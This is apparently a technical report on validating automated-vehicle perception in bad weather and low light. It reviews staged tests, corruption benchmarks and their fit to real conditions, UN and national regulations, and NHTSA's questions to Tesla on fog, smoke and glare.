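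Manufacturers currently have little to gain from this evidence. In the test with a stationary car ahead, the standard part is worth 1.2 points. The extra variations together are worth 0.15 points, divided equally between eight categories. Bad weather is one of these categories, so it is worth less than 0.02 points.

Headlamp glare is unusually easy to stage, and Euro NCAP can ask for a track test to check a manufacturer's claim. *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies a stopped car in the oncoming lane, with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path, so that the test car's camera faces the lights as the pedestrian crosses.

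Euro NCAP lets manufacturers use a simulation to predict the result at every speed and impact point in a test. It then picks a few of these cases at random and repeats them on the track, allowing a difference of up to 2 km/h in impact speed. Random selection prevents the manufacturer from making only the checked cases accurate. But the track is dry and the air is clear, so these checks don't test the simulation's model of rain.

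### Errors that make a weather test misleading

Testing conditions one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian at 60 metres on a dry night and at 70 metres in daytime rain. Both distances are long enough for it to stop from 60 km/h, so it would pass separate tests of darkness and rain. On a wet night, however, the road reflects oncoming headlamps into the camera, and the car detects the pedestrian at only 25 metres but needs 36 metres to stop.

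Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical, since four conditions with three levels each already give 81 combinations. A well-chosen set of nine runs can include every pair of levels from any two conditions, but it can still miss a trigger that needs three conditions together. The developer should add tests for any such triggers that its analysis has already identified, such as driving towards a low sun on a wet road.

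Another error is to have the car detect a dummy through artificial rain but brake on a dry surface. Suppose the car detects the dummy at 25 metres while travelling at 60 km/h. With the grip in the US test, it can brake at about 10 m/s² and stops in 22 metres. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it hits the dummy at about 38 km/h. A dry surface also doesn't reproduce a wet road's reflections or the loss of LiDAR returns from the ground. The team should wet the whole braking zone, not just the part under the nozzles, and measure its grip.

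Teams also sometimes record a fog machine's setting but not the visibility it produced. Fog in a chamber thins as droplets settle and evaporate. If visibility rises from 80 to 130 metres during a session, the detection distance in the fog model rises from 55 to 90 metres. A team that tested the old software first and the new software last would record an improvement of more than 60%, even if the two were identical. To avoid this, it should measure visibility at sensor height throughout every run, store the readings with the sensor data, and alternate between the two versions.

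## Measuring perception with corruption benchmarks

Staging fog or rain for every new version of the perception software is slow and expensive. A corruption benchmark is a much cheaper test. Researchers take sensor data recorded in clear conditions, add fog, snow or noise by computer, and measure how much worse the software performs.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

A corruption benchmark starts with clear images in which people have already labeled the cars, pedestrians and other objects. Adding fog to an image doesn't move anything in it, so the same labels still apply. The researchers choose several corruptions, apply each at several severity levels, and run the detector on every version without retraining it. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, used 15 corruptions at five levels, which makes 75 altered copies of each test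 set. They ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a detector performs on corruptions that weren't in its training data.

Each copy gets a score, usually average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding more objects with fewer false detections. Two figures then summarise the results:

mean performance under corruption = average score over all corruptions and severities

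relative performance = mean performance under corruption / clean score

In this invented example, two detectors both score 40 on clean images. The table gives their scores at severities 1, 2 and 3.

| Corruption | Detector A | A's average | Detector B | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 32, 28, 24 | 28 | 24, 12, 3 | 13 |
| Snow | 30, 26, 22 | 26 | 33, 31, 29 | 31 |
| Brightness | 36, 34, 32 | 34 | 38, 37, 36 | 37 |
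| Noise | 28, 24, 20 | 24 | 33, 31, 29 | 31 |
| All | | 28 | | 28 |

A and B both have a mean performance of 28 and a relative performance of 70%. But in the densest fog, A keeps 60% of its clean score and B keeps less than 8%. Such a drop is even harder to see in the mean of a larger benchmark. With 75 copies, a drop from 24 to 3 in the densest fog lowers the mean by only 0.28 points.

Another weakness of relative performance is that a detector can improve it by doing worse on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues trained three versions of the same detector on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. They trained one on the original images, one on copies repainted in the style of random artworks, and one on both.

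| Training images | Clean score | Mean under corruption | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

The detector trained only on repainted images has the highest relative performance, but the one trained on both sets performs better with and without corruption.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

Michaelis and colleagues adapted their corruptions from a benchmark for image classification. On corrupted images, standard detectors kept only 30 to 60% of the performance they had on clean ones. Only four of the 15 corruptions represent weather or light: snow, frost, fog and brightness. The other 11 are noise, blur and digital distortions such as JPEG compression. The set includes no rain, darkness or low sun.

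In 2023, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C extended the approach to 3D object detectors, with corruptions applied to both LiDAR data and camera images. Related benchmarks covered other perception tasks, such as estimating depth from a camera image.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. Newer models scored better on clean images, but their robustness had improved more slowly. The paper ranks models by their score on the worst corruption at a given severity rather than their average score. This would distinguish the two detectors in the invented example, whose worst scores at severity 3 are 20 for A and 3 for B.

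Researchers can also measure relative performance under real adverse conditions instead of synthetic ones. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset. They then tested the detectors on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC, and divided the average score there by the clear-weather score. The weakest detector, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score, and the largest single drop was 62.9%, at night.

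They attribute these drops entirely to weather and light, but BDD100K was recorded in the United States and ACDC in Switzerland, with different cameras. ACDC also includes matching views in normal conditions, and testing on those would show how much of the drop comes from the change of dataset. Some of the samples are also small. The night score averages four object classes, so a quarter of it depends on just 22 trucks.

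### Do the scores predict performance in real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on real conditions from ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

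They did not count how often two models swapped ranks, but the correlation *r* gives an estimate. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the synthetic test puts a random pair of models in the wrong order with probability 1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 23% |
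| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 17% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 26% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 39% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 41% |

Synthetic snow works well, even though it does not look much like real snow. Synthetic fog is only a little better than guessing, probably because the standard version adds haze without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The night result is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

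Performance under synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than performance under synthetic fog does, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it represents. Similarly, in *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, models rank in almost the same order under lens flare as under haze, with a rank correlation of 0.944.

The individual correlations are also uncertain. The study lists 26 combinations of model and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) for Cityscapes. Even if these 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for the fog correlation would run from about zero to 0.65. Many of them are closely related, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

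The overall correlation does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers do not need to collect images in real bad weather. The results for fog and night are one reason. Models with better clean scores also tend to do better in every condition, so part of the correlation may reflect general quality, which a clean test would show anyway. A correlation also describes the order of the models, not the size of their losses. If every model scored half as much in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer relying on the synthetic score would expect twice the real performance.

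The evidence in the 2019 study is mixed. Michaelis and colleagues used the same three methods to train detectors on only clear-weather or only daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on real images from the same dataset.

| Training images | Synthetic corruptions (Cityscapes) | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 12.2 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
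| Both | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both sets gave the best results in every column, as the benchmark predicted, but its advantage over ordinary training shrank from 41% on the synthetic corruptions to between 1% and 5% in real conditions. Of the other two methods, training on the repainted images did better on the benchmark but clearly worse in real rain, in snow and at night. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors in the last three columns were trained on different images, and many of the "rainy" pictures show only a wet road.

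Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *S2R-Bench*, a dataset for comparing real and simulated conditions. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in winter with a camera, a LiDAR and two radars, and recorded snow, fog and strong light. They then applied four published simulation methods, including the one behind KITTI-C, to recordings from clear conditions. They say their results support the simulation methods, but also report noticeable visual differences between the real and simulated data. They criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving out ice and droplets on the sensor, and cars covered in snow. The real and simulated scenes come from different drives, so differences in traffic could also explain a difference in scores.

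More real data would help settle the question, but there is little of it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a dataset of real images, has only 101 images. S2R-Bench has 1,604 frames of fog, which is only about 24 sequences of 20 seconds each at the dataset's average of 67 frames per sequence.

An average corruption score is therefore reasonable for shortlisting models, but not for choosing between them for driving in fog or darkness. It also does not reliably predict how much performance a particular detector will lose in those conditions.

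### Fog, rain and darkness together

Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, so they can't show what happens in fog at night. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied up to three conditions at once to 7,481 images from KITTI, a German driving dataset. The conditions were fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels, which gave 4,201 settings.

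One study scored three detectors by F1, which combines the share of vehicles found with the share of detections that are correct, and set the pass mark at 0.65.

| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, half-strength fog and lowest light | Settings passed, out of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

In the foggy, dark setting, the detectors rank in the reverse order of their clean scores, and the one with the best clean score is the only one to fail. Such cases are rare. Faster R-CNN passes and YOLO11s fails at only 28 settings, while the opposite happens at 769. The clean score is a good guide to most conditions, but a developer who wants to allow fog at night has to check that combination.

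Three conditions with nine levels each make 729 combinations. Li and colleagues reduced the number of tests by estimating the results of untested settings from nearby ones. At each step, they tested the setting expected to most reduce uncertainty about which settings pass. After an average of 69 tests, the method misjudged at most 5% each of the passing and failing settings in 188 of 190 trials. In the other two trials, it missed one failing setting, out of six in one trial and 13 in the other. The method is thus weakest when few settings fail, and developers might be most inclined to trust it in those cases.

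Each map of passing and failing settings applies to only one detector. Predictions were wrong 34.5% of the time with another detector's map, compared with 0.95% with the detector's own. A developer who changes the detector therefore needs a new map. Li and colleagues do not establish whether such maps hold in natural weather on a new route.

### Noise limits by driving situation

A detection score also doesn't show what the car does after a mistake. In *When and How Severely*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested their company's Alpamayo R1, a model that plans the car's path directly from camera images. It also writes a short explanation of its plan, for example that the car is slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips under eight alterations: four levels of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, a darker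 image and a brighter one.

Over all clips, the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images up to a noise standard deviation (σ) of 50 in the pixel values. This limit varied between driving situations.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured how far each alteration moved the planned path. In 34% of the tests, the model's explanation changed as well, and in those tests the path moved about five times as far on average. They sorted these larger shifts into six bands and called the top two "high-severity". The table shows the five situations with the most data, and its percentages of all tests are calculated from their published counts.

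| Situation | Noise limit (σ) | Tests with a changed explanation | Share of those that were high-severity | High-severity share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Intersection | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |

The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping in lane, but about four times as many of its tests at stop signals ended in a severe change of path. Neither a single noise limit nor an average error shows how often severe changes occur. The strongest noise and the brighter image moved the path by similar distances on average (23.3 and 21.0 metres, summed along the path), but the noise produced about 50% more severe cases. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose that the ODD list both a noise limit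 and a severity figure for each situation.

They argue that traffic lights and crossing traffic remain visible through heavy noise, so failures at intersections are rare but turn a stop into a go or the reverse. The counts show that these failures were more severe than those in lane keeping, but not that they were rarer, because the system's explanation also changed more often at intersections.

The severity figures are better supported than the noise limits. About 71 tests at stop signals were severe, compared with 13 in lane keeping. The noise limits depend on much smaller differences. Across the classified clips, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre over the maximum of 2.209, so the overall limit is 50 rather than 70. When the researchers resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals came out at 70, the highest level tested, only 56% of the time.

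The study did not measure collisions, and a severe change of path is not necessarily dangerous. A car that stops at a green light, for example, departs far from its planned path. The study's noise limits also do not predict the effects of fog, which did the most harm at stop signals and during passing, two of the situations where the model tolerated the most noise.

### Detecting a sign before the car has to brake

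In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, tested whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for a car to brake. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), a speed from which it needs 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road. Five detectors examined the images, and their average confidence that there was a stop sign had to reach 0.75 before the car was within that distance of the sign, and stay at or above that level.

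The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstacles. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun did the most harm, and in many runs the low sun meant darkness. In four of the cases the team describes in detail, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
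|---|---|---|
| Clear day | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rain at night | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Rain by day, some cloud | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain, fog and heavy cloud at night | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |

In the last case, the ambulance alone made the detectors fail, and the weather delayed detection by only another metre or two, although Vassilev and colleagues present the case as an example of compounding conditions. A second set of cases, in which the sign had unusual colours and texture, is better evidence for a weather effect. Confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 on a clear day and 0.02 in dense fog with the sun at 10°. A third case, described as severe glare, is hard to interpret because the sun was set to 10° below the horizon.

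Confidence did not always rise as the car approached the sign. In simulated rain at night, it reached 0.68 at about 16.5 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres. A car that had started to brake might then have released the brakes. The team saw the same effect on a real road, where a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign before it recovered. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance, so detectors can agree and still be wrong. The road tests examined obstruction and do not validate the simulated weather, which the team calls simplified.

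### What the scores leave out

A setting such as "fog, severity 3" has no physical unit, so a developer cannot compare it with a visibility limit. Severity levels are also not comparable between corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog changes an image greatly without destroying its outlines, while one type of noise does much more damage by altering only a few pixels.

Some datasets avoid this problem. Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog according to distance, has three levels that correspond to visibilities (MOR) of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The standard detector in the 2019 study kept 83%, 69% and 51% of its clean score at these levels. Li and colleagues' half-strength fog corresponds to an MOR of 100 metres. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for cameras, LiDAR and radar, also has three calibrated fog densities, and it advises users to check any result against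 real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Even with a unit for the fog, the score doesn't measure how far away the detector can find a vehicle. Li and colleagues counted only vehicles at least 25 pixels tall. In images from KITTI's camera, a car 1.5 metres high is 25 pixels tall at about 43 metres. With the delay and braking from the fog model, a car travelling at about 60 km/h can stop within that distance, so the results provide little evidence about higher speeds.

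Most benchmarks score single images, which can make a detector look worse or better than it is in use. If a detector missed a van in 30% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss the van five times in a row only 0.2% of the time, and software that tracks objects between images could fill the gaps. But fog that hides the van in one image will probably hide it in the next. A single image also can't show droplets building up on a lens.

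Benchmarks often corrupt one sensor's data and leave the others clean, even though real fog degrades the camera and LiDAR together. FogDrive degrades both but, by design, leaves the radar data unchanged, although Smith and colleagues measured a drop in the radar signal in fog.

None of these tests models the effect of weather on the road surface. Vassilev and colleagues kept the stopping distance at 25.55 metres in every simulated scenario, including heavy rain. Their own formula gives about 51 metres on a wet road, so a car that recognised the sign at 30 metres would pass the test but could not stop before reaching the sign on a wet road.

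Adding simulated weather to an image does not change the traffic in it either. Images recorded on a clear day show vehicles at their usual speeds and distances, mostly with their headlights off and with no spray behind them. Adding fog to such an image does not reproduce the drivers who slow down, follow the tail lights ahead too closely, or forget to turn on their own lights.

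## Meeting regulators' demands for evidence

In Europe, Japan and many other places, regulators examine a developer's evidence on weather and light before a vehicle goes on sale, because an authority must first approve that type of vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator examines the evidence later, if a vehicle seems to have a safety defect.

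### Approval before sale or investigation afterwards

To get type approval, a manufacturer applies to a national authority. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints as its technical service, examines the manufacturer's documents and tests the vehicle. Under the 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty, other countries that apply the same regulation accept that approval. A car approved in a country with little snow can therefore be sold in a country with a lot of it, so the evidence has to cover the weather wherever the manufacturer plans to sell the car.

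In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and do not need federal approval. One of these standards covers automatic braking in the dark, but none sets a minimum visibility for automated driving. If a system's weakness in bad weather amounts to a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, NHTSA can still demand documents and test results and seek a recall.

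The two systems require different records from a developer. An applicant for approval prepares an argument about one version of the vehicle, often before that version has been driven much in bad weather. An investigator starts from crashes and can ask about every version on the road, and about past decisions such as why the company changed a warning two years earlier. A developer that keeps only its latest test results could win approval but be unable to answer an investigator's questions.

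### The UN framework of June 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls it the first internationally harmonised framework for the safety and approval of such systems. It has a companion, UN Regulation No. 185, because the two texts fall under separate treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement and serves countries with type approval, while the global regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China.

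Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said in March that both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, records this explanation. The manufacturer therefore chooses its own weather limits and has to justify them, whereas the US braking rule sets a fixed light level and ranges of test speeds.

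According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the description of the operational design domain (ODD) must cover geography, roads, other traffic, and environmental conditions "including weather and lighting". Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that manufacturers must validate the system across the whole ODD. The next table applies the main requirements to the fog model's car, whose declared limit is a visibility (MOR) of 400 metres.

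| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | Example for the fog limit |
|---|---|---|
| ODD description | The conditions in which the system is designed to work | MOR of at least 400 metres at up to 130 km/h |
| Safety management system | Audited processes that cover the vehicle's whole life | A rule for who reviews each case of late braking in fog, and how soon |
| Safety case | A documented argument that there is no unreasonable risk | Why the car can stop within its detection distance at 400 metres |
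| Simulation, track and road tests | Results, with evidence that the test methods are credible | Detection distances in real fog beside the simulated ones |
| Fallback | A safe response when the system cannot continue | Where and how the car stops if visibility falls below 400 metres |
| Monitoring and reporting | Data from service and reports of safety-relevant events | A count of ODD exits in fog and of late detections |

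Bennett Jones notes that the duties on safety management and the safety case extend to suppliers. This matters for glare and droplets because a supplier that changes the coating on a camera's window may change how both affect the camera.

UN News (2026) reports that an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. A competent driver slows down in fog, so a car that stayed at 130 km/h with 200 metres of visibility would fail this standard even if its declared limits allowed that speed.

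Simulation must also meet credibility criteria. Two weeks before the vote, a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a clause under which manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the fog simulation in the earlier example, an entry would need more detail than "validated for fog". A useful one would state that the simulation predicts the detection of a van in daylight at visibilities between 200 and 400 metres, with a 10% margin, and is unsuitable at 100 metres or below.

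The same proposal clarified that the detailed track-test clauses apply when confirmatory track testing takes place or when the rules require it. An authority might therefore accept a fog limit without seeing the car drive in fog. Its decision would then depend on the manufacturer's documents and how well the authority understood them.

### When the framework takes effect, and where

No country applies Regulation No. 185 yet. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. A status report of 17 November on GlobalAutoRegs lists 28 January 2027 as the possible date of entry into force. A party can accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from that date, so the list of countries applying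 it will not be settled until those notices are in.

The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text, and any party that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. NHTSA asked in January whether the draft conflicted with US standards. Since 31 July it has also been collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance, according to an October paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and testing methods. US manufacturers may therefore see the regulation's ideas first in voluntary guidance.

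### What the draft guidance adds on weather and light

A UNECE working party is preparing guidance that explains the clauses and gives examples of evidence. It could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so manufacturers may have to apply for their first approvals without it. The guidance will not add requirements. A proposed introduction in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that the examples are not compulsory and that each safety case must suit the system and its ODD.

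Several proposals for the guidance bear directly on weather, though the wording may still change. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, wanted the passage on dependencies within the ODD to refer to "attributes and their respective values". As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains, values, as well as attributes, can depend on each other. For example, a safety case could include the statement that "sun position and road surface interact", which is true but of little use. Excluding wet roads when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon would give the authority a specific limit to check.

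Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), is that an operator might not need to change the ODD when it enters a new area whose conditions lie within the existing limits, provided that it has considered those conditions. The risk can still change a great deal. Suppose a robotaxi may drive in light snow, which makes up 0.1% of its driving in one city and 5% in another. Its crash rate in snow would count 50 times as heavily in the second city, so the developer should recalculate the overall risk even if the ODD doesn't need to change.

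The engineers' association SAE proposed a correction to the guidance on stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs, features must aim to stop in a safe location after an ODD exit, and obey traffic rules while doing so, whether or not a user can take over. A Level 3 car in fog could not halt in its lane on the grounds that the driver should have taken over. UNECE calls the result a "mitigated risk condition", which has roughly the same role as the minimal risk condition of ISO and SAE and the same abbreviation, MRC.

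A European Commission proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number, but removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This leaves room for weak evidence that this response works. For example, twenty staged stops in fog without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 14%. A developer should give that figure alongside the number of tests, even if the authority doesn't ask for it.

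The draft also deals with weather that harms perception inside the ODD. Under wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a performance degradation within the declared ODD can count as an unreasonable risk if it goes beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation". Droplets on a working camera could qualify. But nobody can tell whether a degradation was expected unless the manufacturer has recorded what it expected. Repeated detections at 150 metres are clearly abnormal if the safety case gives a detection distance of 270 metres at a visibility of 400 metres, but they are open to argument if it says only that the car "operates in light fog".

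Some questions remained open in October. A British paper set out three ways to handle recording what happens after certain ODD exits, and another found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching provision for assessing them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed that a car go straight to a safe stop if there is too little time for a handover. That change would apply when the camera recognises a fog bank only seconds before the car reaches it.

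### Detection range in UN Regulation No. 157

The older UN Regulation No. 157 covers only Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It applied at speeds up to 60 km/h from 2021 and has applied up to 130 km/h since an amendment took effect in 2023. Unlike the new framework, it sets minimum distances at which the car must detect what is ahead. The technical service checks the manufacturer's declared detection range in track tests.

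The next table compares some of those minimums with the stopping distance in the fog model, which assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s².

| Top speed | Minimum forward detection range | Stopping distance in the fog model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 43 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 73 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 181 m |

From 80 km/h upwards, the minimums roughly match the stopping distance of a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after the same delay. A car with exactly the minimum range at 130 km/h could therefore stop in time on a good road. If it could brake at only 4 m/s², it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 57 km/h. A developer who wants to allow 130 km/h on wet roads needs more range than the regulation requires. The alternative is a lower speed limit in the wet.

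The regulation allows for the fact that no car can reach these distances in all conditions. The system must detect environmental conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for example by refusing to activate, handing control back to the driver or slowing down when visibility is too low. The regulation also lists bad weather as an example of an unplanned event, and the system must request a takeover as soon as it detects such an event.

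This part has no numbers; the manufacturer describes its measures, and the technical service assesses the description. The 2021 text on the legal-research site Lexploria requires the active system not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It directs the service to the manufacturer's safety approach particularly for conditions that the track tests leave out, which will usually include dense fog. The figure of 150 metres is therefore evidence about a car in good conditions, not about how far the same car can see when visibility is 200 metres, for which the fog model gives 139 metres.

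### Rules in the EU, the UK, China and California

These four also leave the choice of weather limits largely to the manufacturer, but they differ in what the manufacturer has to disclose and who checks it.

| Place | Rule | What it means for weather and light |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | The system must recognise and anticipate the limits of its ODD, and perform a minimum risk manoeuvre on reaching one |
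| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government judges a vehicle by the locations and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself |
| China | GB 44721:2026, for Levels 3 and 4 | If a Level 3 user does not take over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| California | Deployment rules adopted in 2018 | The manufacturer names the conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which the vehicle cannot drive itself reliably |

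The EU rule appears in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026. ETSC found that the draft required the vehicle to recognise and anticipate its limits, but its testing provisions did not explicitly require anyone to check that it did. An authority could run such a check, for instance as part of the tests on environmental conditions, but ETSC wanted it on the minimum list of tests. The objection is strong for fog, since a car can pass every test inside its ODD and still fail to detect that it has left the ODD. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, later published guidance on the authority's own tests and on the ODD.

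The British act's safety standard refers to "careful and competent human drivers", which is close to the UN's wording. The act mentions circumstances rather than weather, but rain and darkness are natural examples of circumstances that could limit a vehicle's use. Britain is also a party to the 1958 Agreement, and Gardner expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

China published its standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rule was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions, so the Chinese description of the ODD presumably covers weather and lighting too.

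California's 2018 rules had the most direct requirement of the four. A manufacturer that named fog as a condition in which its vehicle could not operate reliably also had to explain how the vehicle would safely leave automated driving if it encountered fog. The explanation did not have to include a visibility in metres, and the state's announcement of its approval for Drive Pilot did not include one.

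### What NHTSA asked Tesla about fog, smoke and glare

NHTSA was much more specific in its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 about crashes in low visibility involving cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD). Requests 7 and 8 concern what the system can detect and how quickly it reacts when it can no longer detect enough.

| Subject | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Detection | The maximum distance at which the system detects something |
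| Classification | The maximum distance at which it identifies what it has detected |
| Relative speed | The accuracy of its measurements |
| Recognition | The time from when an obscurant first comes into view until the system recognises it |
| Decision | The time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| Alert | The time from first detection until any alert to the driver |
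| Disengagement | The time from the alert until the system disengages, and any braking or steering by then |
| Unrecognised conditions | Any reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise |

Each of the first three rows requires separate answers for clear, well-lit conditions, for fog, for smoke, and for glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must give the visibility or fog density at which each figure applies. If it has no such measurements, it must provide comparable test data or, failing that, explain in detail how performance should differ from that in clear conditions.

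Detection and classification distances need separate figures because they can differ widely. Suppose a camera in fog detects something in the lane at 120 metres but does not identify it as a car until 50 metres. If the software brakes only for objects it has identified, the automated vehicle has 50 metres to stop, but from 80 km/h it needs 73 metres.

A maximum detection distance can also overstate the system's performance. A detector that once found a van at 200 metres in fog may usually find vans at 90. To judge whether the car can stop, an engineer needs the distance by which the detector has found the van almost every time, like the 19-out-of-20 measure in the simulation example. A developer should supply both this distance and the maximum.

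The time intervals overlap, so adding them all up overstates the total. The time to a decision and the time to an alert both start when the system detects the problem. Suppose it detects a fog bank 1.5 seconds after the bank comes into view, alerts the driver 0.5 seconds later and disengages after another 3 seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers 153 metres in those 5 seconds. If the bank first came into view at 150 metres, the driver gets control back about 3 metres inside the fog.

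The request for a list of unrecognised conditions may be the hardest to answer. Tesla can list those it has found in tests or crashes, but a monitor gives no signal when it misses something. To answer honestly, Tesla has to explain how it searched, for example by comparing the monitor's record with readings from a separate visibility sensor.

### Alerts, error counts and public claims

In Request 14, NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requested any studies of the effect on drivers. A monitor that recognises fog in time can still fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice a silent yellow message.

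Tesla has to document two versions of its visibility software by giving the size of the training and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the alarm threshold. It must also count the correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the software correctly gave no alarm. These four counts are enough to calculate the share of fog cases that the software detects and its false-alarm rate.

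The four counts can mislead, however, if the test data contain far more fog than ordinary driving does. The monitor from the earlier example detects 95% of fog and gives a false alarm in 1% of clear conditions. In a test with 1,000 foggy scenes and 1,000 clear ones, it produces 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are right. On the road, with fog 0.5% of the time, only 32% of its alarms are right. An investigator therefore also needs to know how common fog is in normal driving.

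Request 16 concerns the opposite error. Tesla must describe changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs. The wording is meant to reveal whether raising the alarm threshold to prevent unnecessary braking made the monitor miss more fog.

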